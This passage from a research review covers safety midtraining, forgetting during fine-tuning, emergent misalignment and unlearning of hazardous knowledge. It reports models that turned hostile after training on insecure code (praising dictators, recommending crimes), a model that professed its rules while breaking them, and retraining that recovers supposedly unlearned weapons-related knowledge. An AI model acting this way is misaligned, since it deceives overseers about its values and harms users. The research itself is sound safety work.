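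Starting earlier also meant using more safety data, so timing and quantity changed together. Sam and colleagues point out that more of this data didn't consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing has an effect of its own. Their results don't contradict those of Tice and colleagues, because they tested no start later than 60% and measured a different kind of behavior.

### The same data in midtraining and in SFT

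In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (October 2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model write out its reasoning about harmful and ordinary prompts, then compared using that reasoning as SFT data with using it as midtraining data. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful response. The rate was 22.8% when the reasoning was used as SFT data, the same as with standard reasoning SFT, and 7.5% when it was used as midtraining data.

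The order of training can't explain this difference, because both models were trained on the same reasoning data directly from the base model. The difference must come from how they were trained on it. In midtraining, the loss covered every token, including the prompts, which SFT usually masks. The batches, learning rates or number of passes may also have differed. The result gives reason to examine the usual SFT settings, but it provides little evidence that values need to be taught first.

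Their experiments on later training bear more directly on that question. The midtrained 4-billion-parameter model had an attack success rate of 5.5% after SFT with equal amounts of safety and general data, and 7.6% after SFT with general data alone. Without midtraining, the rates were 10.8% and 13.6%, so leaving out the safety data raised the rate by a similar number of percentage points in both models. In RL, the effects differed much more. Removing the safety tasks and rewards lowered the final safety score by 13.2 points for the model without midtraining, but by only 1.4 points for the midtrained one. These tests measure refusals, and a model could refuse a harmful request for many reasons, so they don't show which values it learned.

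### When a few examples conflict with the documents

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens under less favourable conditions. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can choose a crew by following a charter, with rules about skill, specialties and how much work each crew has already had, or it can maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

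The team trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. They trained a second copy on documents about clerks who maximise profit, and a third on unrelated text. After general instruction tuning, each copy trained on 8,192 demonstrations in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. The team then tested the models on cases where the two choices differed. In other versions, they replaced 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with examples that favoured only one motive. The table shows how often each model chose the charter's crew.

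| Midtraining documents | All demonstrations ambiguous | 2% favour the cheapest crew | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

The first column shows results from repeating the cheese experiment with a much larger model. The same demonstrations led to opposite choices, depending on the documents that came before them. But 164 conflicting examples cut the charter model's rate from 90% to 13%, and increasing the midtraining to a billion tokens raised it only to 17%. Baines and colleagues say the reversal works in both directions, although after the opposite change the profit model still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's crew (46% to 38%).

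The paper gives three different sizes for the conflicting data: 45,000 tokens, 80,000 tokens and, in an appendix, 180,000 tokens. All three are tiny compared with 190 million. Responses make up only about 2% of each demonstration, so if training masked the prompts, the loss covered at most about 4,000 conflicting tokens.

The result is less strange than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 8,028 demonstrations fit both motives and so add nothing in the formula above. The 164 examples were the only SFT evidence about which motive to follow, and all of them favoured profit. When they favoured the charter instead, the rate for the model with unrelated documents rose from 37% to 77%, most of the way to the rate achieved with 190 million tokens of documents.

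The formula doesn't explain every result. In another version of the experiment, 10% of the demonstrations favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous. The opposing demonstrations should have roughly cancelled out and left the earlier preference in place, but most of the effect of midtraining disappeared. Contradictory examples may push a model towards a third rule, or towards memorising individual cases.

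Asking the models about their values didn't reveal the change. The charter model with 2% conflicting examples recalled the rules as well as the one without them, and was about as likely to state a preference for following rules over making a profit. But when it assigned crews, its preference for the charter's crew fell sharply as that crew became more expensive, whereas the preference of the model with only ambiguous examples stayed about the same.

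### Rules that no demonstration shows

Developers hope to use documents to teach conduct they can't demonstrate. To test this, Baines and colleagues used demonstrations that always followed the charter but involved only five of its seven rules for choosing a crew. The documents described all seven. Models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly with or without the documents, so SFT alone was enough for those. On cases that depended on the other two rules, the documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

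About half of the charter documents contained worked examples of a clerk applying a rule. When the team replaced the worked examples of the two undemonstrated rules with general descriptions, the gain on those rules shrank. In a separate test on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with ambiguous SFT, the full set of documents raised charter choices from 22% to 65%. With no worked examples for any rule, the rate reached only 37%. Much of the benefit of midtraining may therefore come from the worked examples, which are similar to demonstrations.

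The team found less transfer in a second setting, an invented programming language called Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons and a truth value can be "Perhaps". SFT on four of the language's rules made the models less likely to follow four other rules that had appeared only in documents.

Midtraining also had less effect when the team replaced SFT on the ambiguous task with RL, using a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. With SFT, the charter documents raised the share of charter choices from 20% to 40% according to the full results, although the paper's text gives the gain as 34%. With RL and no written reasoning, the gain was only 8%. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. One possible reason is that adding up prices is easier than applying a series of tie-breaking rules, and so earned the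 reward more reliably.

According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI's study also found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during reasoning post-training, with no clear improvement on more realistic chat and agent tests. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that RL on realistic scenarios improved conduct across dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training tasks. Good generalisation therefore doesn't always require training on documents before SFT.

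### Differences that could reconcile the results

The most important difference is probably whether later training agreed with the documents. Li and colleagues used demonstrations that followed the specification, and Anthropic's later training was either generic or aimed at harmlessness. The charter documents also had a strong effect when the demonstrations were ambiguous, but lost most of it when the only informative demonstrations favoured the other motive.

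The similarity between the demonstrations and the test also matters. The conflicting examples came from the same task as the test, so they showed the model directly what to do there. The email agents in Li and colleagues' test faced a situation unlike any of their demonstrations. A few bad examples about trading crews might have little effect on how a model behaves as an email agent. The charter model kept giving the same answers to general questions about rules and profit, but its choice of crews had shown that such answers can predict its actions poorly.

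The values were also different. The charter is an arbitrary procedure that the models had never seen, while pretraining text contains many objections to blackmail. Documents about good conduct may mainly strengthen familiar ideas, which should be easier than teaching new tie-breaking rules. Some failures on the charter's undemonstrated rules could also have occurred because the model didn't use a rule it had stored, as in the experiments on biomedical questions. That can't explain the drop from 90% to 13%, because the model had applied the same rules correctly before it saw the conflicting examples.

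Demonstrations might connect better with the documents if they included reasons. In the published example from the trading world, the response is a single line that names a crew without explaining why the clerk chose it. Baines and colleagues tried adding phrases about the charter to the responses and saw no strong effect. But these phrases were much shorter than the explanations in Anthropic's data, and they tested them only on the 12-billion-parameter model with ambiguous demonstrations.

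Repeating the agent experiment with a few SFT examples in which an assistant breaks a rule to reach a goal could separate these possibilities. If the email agents still behaved well, distance from the conflicting examples would be the likely reason. If they didn't, the low rates in the favourable studies would depend on very clean SFT data.

### What this means for a separate SFT stage

The evidence supports adding a stage before SFT more than it supports merging SFT with earlier training. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training on documents without matching demonstrations worked less well than training on both, and the trading models were inconsistent in following rules that had not been demonstrated. The added stage can also be small, since theirs used 41 million tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of the text used to pretrain Olmo 3 32B.

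The conflicting examples show that the SFT data still needs checking. Two million demonstrations, many of them written by other companies' models, could easily include thousands in which an assistant finishes a task by ignoring a rule. If few other examples bear on that choice, these could affect the model's behavior more than the documents do. A separate SFT stage lets a developer remove such examples without repeating the earlier training. To check the result, the developer needs tests in which the intended motive and other possible motives lead to different actions, because the charter model still gave answers supporting its rules in conversation after it had mostly stopped following them.

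## Forgetting and unintended changes outside the training examples

If a developer replaces the demonstrations that taught a model to ignore a rule and trains again, the model may follow the rule, but its other behaviour may also change. All of the network's behaviour depends on the same weights, and the SFT loss is computed only on the demonstrations. If they contain no French or arithmetic, an update can make the model slightly worse at either without raising the loss. In pretraining, French and arithmetic keep appearing in the data, so later updates undo much of this kind of damage, but a narrow SFT run lacks the examples needed to do so.

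### Measuring forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a loss of performance on earlier tasks after training on new data. McCloskey and Cohen described it in small neural networks in 1989. Measuring it takes two sets of tests, one for the new task and one for old tasks. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on maths, chemistry questions or software tool use. They tested each version on new questions of the same type, then measured forgetting as the drop in performance on six unrelated benchmarks, which cover areas such as common sense, exam knowledge, coding and instruction following.

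One training method may forget less than another only because it learned less, so a single run of each is a poor basis for comparison. For example, one method might gain 20 points on the new task and lose 8 on the old ones, while another gains 5 and loses 1. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared how much old-task performance each method retained at the same new-task accuracy.

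In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues called one form of this trade-off an "alignment tax", meaning a loss of ability that comes with training a model to behave as people want. After RL, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on benchmarks for reading comprehension, sentence completion and French-to-English translation. To counter this, they mixed the RL updates with updates that raised the probability of pretraining text. Scores improved on all the affected benchmarks and rose above GPT-3's on sentence completion, but stayed below GPT-3's on reading comprehension and translation. People liked the answers about as much as before. A stronger penalty for moving away from the SFT model worked less well, because it lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored reading comprehension.

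### SFT and RL on unfamiliar rules

InstructGPT's alignment tax arose during RL, but most later comparisons find that SFT does more damage. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks whose rules they could change. One was a card game in which the model combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other was street navigation, with compass directions in training and instructions such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. The table shows accuracy under the unfamiliar rules.

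| Task | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, cards as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text (per step) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images (per step) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% probably happened because the model was still answering "north" when the prompt required "left". SFT had taught it to ignore a part of the prompt that never varied in training. Lost spatial skill is a less likely cause, since random guesses among the four turning instructions would be right far more than 1.3% of the time. The RL gains on the card game are only about 3 points, so "generalizes" overstates that result. RL also started from a model already trained with SFT, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to stabilise the output format.

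### How far the outputs move

Chu and colleagues tested new versions of the trained task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found a similar contrast between RL and SFT when they tested unrelated abilities. As the model improved at the new task, its scores on benchmarks of those abilities barely changed with RL but fell substantially with SFT. The fall was greatest when the new task was maths, where even a small improvement came with a sharp drop in the benchmark scores.

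They looked for a measurement that would predict the amount of forgetting whatever the method, and the best one was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model and the fine-tuned one. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(original ‖ tuned) = Σ p_original(y) × log [p_original(y) / p_tuned(y)]

The sum runs over all possible responses y. To take a case with just two, imagine that a model solves a certain problem by algebra 80% of the time and by trial and error 20% of the time, and always gets the right answer. After SFT on a mixture of solutions, it uses each method half the time. The divergence is

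0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 ≈ 0.19

If all the demonstrations used trial and error and the model ended up using it 95% of the time, the divergence would be about 1.91 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping them would make the first result 0.22.

The model's accuracy is 100% in every version of this example, so RL that rewards only correct answers creates no pressure to change the 80/20 split, whereas SFT moves the model towards whatever split the demonstrations have. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue that this is why RL causes less forgetting. RL trains on responses the current model produces, called "on-policy" training, so it tends to find a solution near the original model.

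They tested the idea in a very small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit. The KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, compared with 34–58% for measures of how far the weights moved. This counts against a suggestion by Zhao, Gong and colleagues that forgetting happens mainly in the final layers because the weights change most there, although a toy network can't show whether the same is true of language models.

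The most convincing part of the study changes the training labels directly. The team calculated which of the always-correct labellings was closest to the original network's predictions, and SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL. Separately, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. The SFT loss itself therefore doesn't seem to cause the extra forgetting. RL's use of wrong answers doesn't explain its advantage either, because a version of RL that learned only from correct responses retained old abilities about as well as ordinary RL.

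The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting is weaker in language models. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting there. They don't know why a shift on the new task should damage old abilities. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with RL than with SFT, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, which explains about 27% of the variation. It estimated the divergence from 100 examples, and noise in that estimate would weaken the correlation. Still, some models had a higher divergence and forgot less, so measuring the divergence can't replace testing old abilities.

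### Training on the model's own wording

If SFT causes forgetting because the demonstrations are unlike what the model would write, rewriting them should reduce the forgetting. *iSDFT* (2026) describes a 2024 method in which the model rewrites each demonstration in its own words before ordinary SFT.

Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, work out what the ideal rewritten data would be. It should keep the content of the expert's answer and otherwise stay as close as possible to the original model, which gives

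p_target(response) ∝ p_original(response) for acceptable responses, and 0 for all others

If the original model gives three acceptable solutions probabilities of 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001, the training data should contain them in the proportions 60%, 30% and 10%. The model may almost never solve a hard problem by itself, so Karan and colleagues start from the expert's solution and change it gradually. Their program proposes a rewrite and rejects it if it no longer reaches the right answer. Otherwise, the program tends to keep the rewrite if the original model gives it a higher probability than the previous version. After training on chemistry problems, the model that used the rewritten solutions had learned more and retained more than models trained on the original solutions or with a leading on-policy method. The preprint dates from October 2026, so the result still needs independent replication.

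That on-policy method comes from Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. One copy of the model gets the question and a demonstration, and another gets only the question. The second copy writes a response, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the first. On a tool-use task, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them with the demonstration in its prompt. With the demonstration, its outputs were 0.68 nats from the original model's, compared with 1.26 nats for a model after ordinary SFT. When the team trained one model on three skills in turn, the model lost much of each skill under SFT as training on the next began, but kept them under the new method.

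Researchers disagree about whether the model has to write fresh responses throughout training or whether a fixed set in its own style is enough. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) compared the two on coding problems. A model trained by SFT on its own earlier successes scored 42.7 on new coding problems, and the on-policy version scored 48.8. On four tests of other abilities, used to measure forgetting, the averages were only one point apart, at 41.4 for SFT and 42.4 for the on-policy version. *iSDFT* cites a 2026 study in which a model forgot more under on-policy training of this kind. Demonstrations close to the model's own style probably remove a good part of SFT's disadvantage, and fresh responses seem to matter more for learning the new task than for keeping old abilities.

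### Emergent misalignment

Benchmark scores may not reveal a change in the model's character. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a narrow set of bad examples could cause such a change, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw. The models then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) mentions praise for dictators and recommendations to commit crimes.

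GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the team that tested the model chose those eight because they showed interesting behaviour, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% rate is the better estimate of how common the behaviour was. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a rate of about 50% for the later GPT-4.1.

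Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. Training on secure code had no such effect, so fine-tuning on code wasn't enough to cause it. In the other, they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a security course. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that this version didn't produce the effect either.

The responses were almost the same in both versions, so learning to write insecure code wasn't enough to make the model hostile. A possible reason follows from the previous section's formula for weighing two motives. A well-meaning assistant would seldom hide a flaw in code that someone plans to use, so a malicious assistant is much more likely than a helpful one to produce each original example. But a helpful assistant would also supply flawed code for a class, so the same response to the changed request is only weak evidence of motive.

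### How often the effect appears

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They asked each model to complete 240 sentences, such as one beginning "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code wrote that it would go after the person with a gun. They counted a model trained on insecure code as misaligned only if it scored significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code.

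Only two of the 12 models did so in both of their training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others did so in one run. However, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found clearly harmful answers from four models with 27 to 32 billion parameters after training on insecure code. The tests could account for much of the disagreement, because that paper used real prompts from chatbot users rather than unfinished sentences. The effect is real, but its frequency varies too much between models and tests for a single rate to be very informative.

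### A persona or a simpler solution

One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning on insecure code makes a malicious character more likely in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* offers direct evidence. It identifies a small set of directions in the activations that exists before fine-tuning and is common to four unrelated kinds of harmful data. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned on such data raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

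Soligo and colleagues (2026) emphasise which rule is easiest to learn. The rules "give harmful answers" and "give harmful answers about code, and behave normally otherwise" both fit every training example. The narrower rule needs an extra condition, and learning it doesn't improve the model's fit to any example. Training may settle on the broad rule because it reaches a low loss more easily. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning-rate schedules in search of a solution that fitted the examples equally well and did less harm elsewhere. They found no large improvement, but acknowledge that their schedules may not have led to truly different solutions.

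Li, Dai and colleagues object to the idea of a general evil persona. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each test prompt was from the training examples. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data got more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 across 12 pairings of model and dataset. The rate of misaligned answers also fell by about half on average when they changed the format of the datasets, for example by turning bad medical advice into short functions that returned the same advice. If a persona had taken over the whole model, its answers should not depend so much on the topic and layout of a question.

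Averaging over groups of up to 20 prompts and using the best-performing layer probably make the correlation look stronger than it is for single prompts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues predicted scores from activations recorded before fine-tuning and explained only 22–52% of the variation. Li, Dai and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned models with models that had only been instructed to be evil. In the instructed models, the correlation with distance averaged −0.08, but it was +0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for Olmo. The fine-tuned Olmo's correlation (−0.65) was almost the same as the instructed Olmo's, so for that model the comparison doesn't separate fine-tuning from a persona.

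These explanations are compatible. Strengthening a character that the network already represents may be the simplest change that fits the examples, and the character may appear mostly in situations that resemble those examples. To distinguish between the explanations, researchers could block the persona directions and check that the model learns to write insecure code equally well. If it does and behaves normally elsewhere, the persona probably caused the spread. If some other broad change appears instead, a general preference for simple solutions is a more likely cause.

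Li, Dai and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that training on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, can also cause emergent misalignment. A specifically malicious persona doesn't explain this result well, because nothing in such examples suggests an intention to harm. Both a broader rule, such as saying what most people would object to, and a contrarian character explain it better.

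### What limits the side effects, and what it costs

Replaying old data directly counters forgetting because the loss then covers some of the old abilities. For InstructGPT, replay reduced reward only slightly but didn't fully reverse the forgetting. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that the old data may be unavailable, as it often is for someone adapting another company's model. Penalties that hold the model near its starting point avoid this problem but take extra memory and computation.

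Smaller updates are the easiest remedy. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) cites a finding that LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning. For emergent misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that didn't differ significantly from its secure-code counterpart. OpenAI's service doesn't provide such copies, so for GPT-4o they lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default.

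| Remedy | Misalignment | Share of the trained task retained |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early, insecure code (7 affected runs) | No significant difference | 93% on average, 75% at worst |
| Lower learning rate, GPT-4o | Down by 76.5% | 97.7% |
| Stopping early, reckless medical advice | Appears after 39% of the task, on average | Below 90% in every case |

A test with 720 responses can miss a small effect, so "no significant difference" doesn't rule one out. Under prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early copy of one of the two consistently affected models did about as badly as the fully trained one. Stopping early failed on medical advice, probably because the task itself is to endanger people, which is much closer to what the test measures.

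Other methods change what the model learns from the examples. Schreiber and Goldstein describe inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, applying the idea behind the security-course control. It reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, but suitable prompts could still bring much of the behaviour back. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* reports that removing unwanted directions from the activations during training reduced misalignment roughly tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. This method requires separate interpretability work for each model.

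More varied examples address the cause of the problem. If the card game's training prompts had used several values for the jack, a model that ignored the stated rule would have had a high loss. Including good answers on other subjects would likewise raise the loss of a model that had become harmful in general. The main drawback is the work of producing and checking the extra data, which is hard to estimate because it depends on how many situations the developer can anticipate.

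Tests outside the training distribution are therefore still necessary, as Anthropic's held-out assessment showed for blackmail. Testing eight saved copies with Schreiber and Goldstein's sentences requires grading 5,760 responses, and the secure-code comparison doubles the number of training runs. One kind of test is also not enough, because training on insecure code made a model more harmful or less truthful in 15 cases, but only five of them showed both changes.

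## Whether fine-tuning removes an ability or only stops its use

Developers sometimes want a model to lose an ability. Pretraining uses so much text that a base model may learn facts useful for making a biological weapon, or someone's private details, before anyone checks for them. Training the model not to use this knowledge can lower its test scores to those of a model that never had it. But the knowledge may still be in the weights, and other people may be able to recover it if the developer publishes the weights or offers fine-tuning as a service. Abilities that a model seems to forget by accident during SFT may also remain, since the lost scores may be easy to restore.

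### Suppression and removal

A change to a model suppresses an ability if the model no longer shows it but can regain it far faster than a model that never learned it. A change removes the ability if regaining it costs about as much as learning it for the first time. A ratio expresses the difference:

relearning ratio = training needed to regain the ability / training needed by a model that never had it

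Both models train on the same data with the same settings. If the changed model needs 100 steps and the comparison model needs 1,000, the ratio is 0.1, which indicates suppression. A ratio near 1 indicates removal. Researchers have not agreed on a dividing line, and a change can also remove part of an ability and suppress the rest.

The comparison model is necessary because a model that regains a skill in 100 steps may have kept most of it, or 100 steps may be enough to teach that skill to any competent model.

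A model's refusal can't show whether fine-tuning removed an ability or only stopped its use. The refusal may depend on the first few tokens of the answer, and modest further training can weaken the effect of refusal training.

A wrong answer doesn't show that the ability is gone either. Suppose a model is asked whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and its logits are 5 for 1948 (the right answer) and 1 for 1949, which gives 1948 a probability of 0.98. If training lowers the logit for 1948 by 6 whenever the question is about this organisation, the probability drops to 0.12. The model now usually gives the wrong year, but its weights still contain the right one, and anything that cancels the reduction brings it back. A model with no information about the date would give each year a probability of about 0.5, so a reliably wrong answer is a sign that the information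 is still there.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use this question to define removal for a single fact. Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge and keep the rest. If Y is the right answer, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning, then the fact is gone only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

I is the mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. If the organisation had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning should be the same, apart from the randomness of training. The weights in the example fail this condition, because training would have lowered the logit for 1949 in that case. The definition only works for facts that are practically impossible to guess from general knowledge.

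### Retraining on some facts and testing the others

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a network with billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger designed a test that estimates it. They make a model unlearn a set of facts, which they split at random into two parts, T and V. They then retrain the model on T and test it on V. The answers about V can't be worked out from T, so if unlearning removed all the facts from the weights, the model should do no better than chance. If it does better, the facts in V must still have been in the weights.

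This reasoning depends on the two parts being independent. Suppose T contained the statement that the World Health Organization turned 50 in 1998, and V contained the question of when it was founded. Retraining on T would then teach the model the answer, so a correct answer would not show that the fact had still been in the weights. Independence also allows a stronger test, because researchers can retrain for much longer. If they retrained on the facts they were testing, they would have to stop early to avoid teaching them again.

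To get independent facts, Deeb and Roger collected major events of the twentieth century with their dates, and grouped the subjects of the MMLU exam into ten categories with little shared information. They also filtered WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, because some of its questions rely on the same information and others test skills. A fourth set paired invented names with random birth years. These facts were certain to be unrelated, but the model first had to learn them through fine-tuning.

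The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. The team unlearned the facts as plain text, then retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, since unlearning should affect a fact in any format. The team used three main unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the loss on the unwanted facts while lowering it on other text. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disrupts the network's activations on unwanted subjects and preserves them elsewhere. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. For the main results, the team allowed accuracy on other material to fall by at most 5%.

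They measured success with

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, but this includes answers that a model would get right by guessing. If the original model scores 64% on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 56%. Since guessing gives 25%, the unlearned model has regained about 80% of the original's advantage over chance. The team also chose the learning rate that worked best on the test questions, which raises the recovery rate slightly. Neither correction changes the conclusion that these methods had mostly hidden the facts.

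Unlearning looked more robust for facts learned in recent fine-tuning. Benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them may therefore make a method look better than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

### How training can leave an ability intact

A study of very small networks had already suggested how training could hide an ability without destroying it. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used software called Tracr to convert written programs directly into network weights, so they knew exactly what each network could do.

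One such network might count how often the letter "a" occurs in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count another letter, such as "b", on strings that always had a fixed number more of "b" than of "a". The network could get every training example right by counting "a" as before and adding that number. Jain and colleagues call this a "wrapper", a small transformation on top of an ability that remains intact. The wrapper would fail on strings without that fixed difference.

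The team found wrappers both in these networks and in others that had learned their abilities from text generated by an artificial grammar. Deleting a few weights or neurons could bring back the original behaviour, and a simple classifier could still recover the original answers from the network's activations. When the team retrained a network on part of its pretraining data, the ability returned after a few steps. Experiments on a language model trained on short children's stories gave similar results.

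Jain and colleagues studied only fine-tuning at low learning rates, often between a tenth and a thousandth of the pretraining rate. The Olmo SFT run described earlier used about a twelfth, so their conclusion covers ordinary SFT. Longer training or higher learning rates could do more damage. Their tasks were also far simpler than those of a chat assistant.

Later work looked for similar inhibition in full language models. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, made two 3-billion-parameter models from the Llama and Qwen families unlearn facts about celebrities. To estimate how much each neuron contributed to the right answer, they used

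contribution = activation × (gradient of the right answer's probability with respect to that activation)

If unlearning had removed the facts, the positive contributions, which support the answer, should have shrunk. For most methods, the larger change was an increase in negative contributions, which work against the answer. So the neurons that supported the answer still largely did so, but others counteracted them.

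The team then retrained the models on a tenth of the unlearned facts and tested them on others. The Llama model scored 92% before unlearning and 0% after it. Retraining raised its score to between 18% and 68%, depending on the unlearning method. Retraining on 1,000 general instruction examples raised it to between 14% and 33%. The smaller recoveries are weak evidence that the model still had the knowledge. Yang and colleagues stopped unlearning when accuracy reached 33%, about the level of random guessing, so the 0% score probably means that they counted only questions the model then got wrong. Retraining changes the model's guesses, and some of the new guesses will be right by luck, but luck can't explain a recovery to 68%.

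Another experiment added to gradient difference a penalty that stops negative contributions from growing. After retraining on a tenth of the facts, the Llama model scored 15%, compared with 48% without the penalty. This supports the idea that inhibition accounts for a good part of the hidden knowledge.

### Keeping knowledge out during pretraining

The most direct way to keep a model from learning about a subject is data filtering, in which a developer removes documents on that subject before pretraining. The resulting model also serves as the comparison for the relearning ratio.

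Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, compared filtering training data with unlearning after training. They trained networks of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens. A weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A third network trained on everything and then underwent RMU, an unlearning method. For a fourth, they confined biology to a separate group of parameters and deleted those parameters after training. They then trained each version on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until its loss on biology matched that of an ordinary, unfiltered network.

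| Version | Steps to match the ordinary network | Biology tokens used | Steps relative to strict filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything, then RMU | 50 | 13 million | 0.14 |
| Weak filtering | 325 | 85 million | 0.93 |
| Strict filtering | 350 | 92 million | 1.00 |
| Separable parameters, deleted | 350 | 92 million | 1.00 |

The strictly filtered network needed about two-thirds of the full training set's roughly 137 million biology tokens to catch up, while the unlearned network needed less than a tenth. By this measure, RMU suppressed the knowledge and deleting the separate parameters removed it.

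The result comes from one small network and one unlearning method. It is also based on loss rather than tests such as WMDP, because networks this small can't give meaningful answers on them. Even the strictly filtered network had probably learned a little biology from articles on other subjects, so it is an imperfect example of a model that never had the knowledge.

To make the parameters separable, the team reserved one of the 32 attention heads in each layer for biology, along with 64 of the 4,096 units in the feed-forward part. Training on articles labeled as biology updated only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, the program set the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. Training on the remaining articles updated all the weights.

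The main advantage over filtering is that some mislabelled text does little harm. In a separate experiment, the team trained a network of 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its Spanish. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the network was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary one trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. The network seems to learn Spanish mainly in the reserved weights, so even unlabelled Spanish text mostly updates them. Leakage of Spanish into the other weights decreased as the networks grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. The trend is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about networks a thousand times larger.

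The method needs about 5–6% more computation to reach the same general performance. The network may resist relearning partly because it is slightly worse overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered networks that were equally good at general text, its later relearning was similar to that of a weakly filtered one. But a developer gets two models from one training run, and could give trusted users the one that still has the reserved weights.

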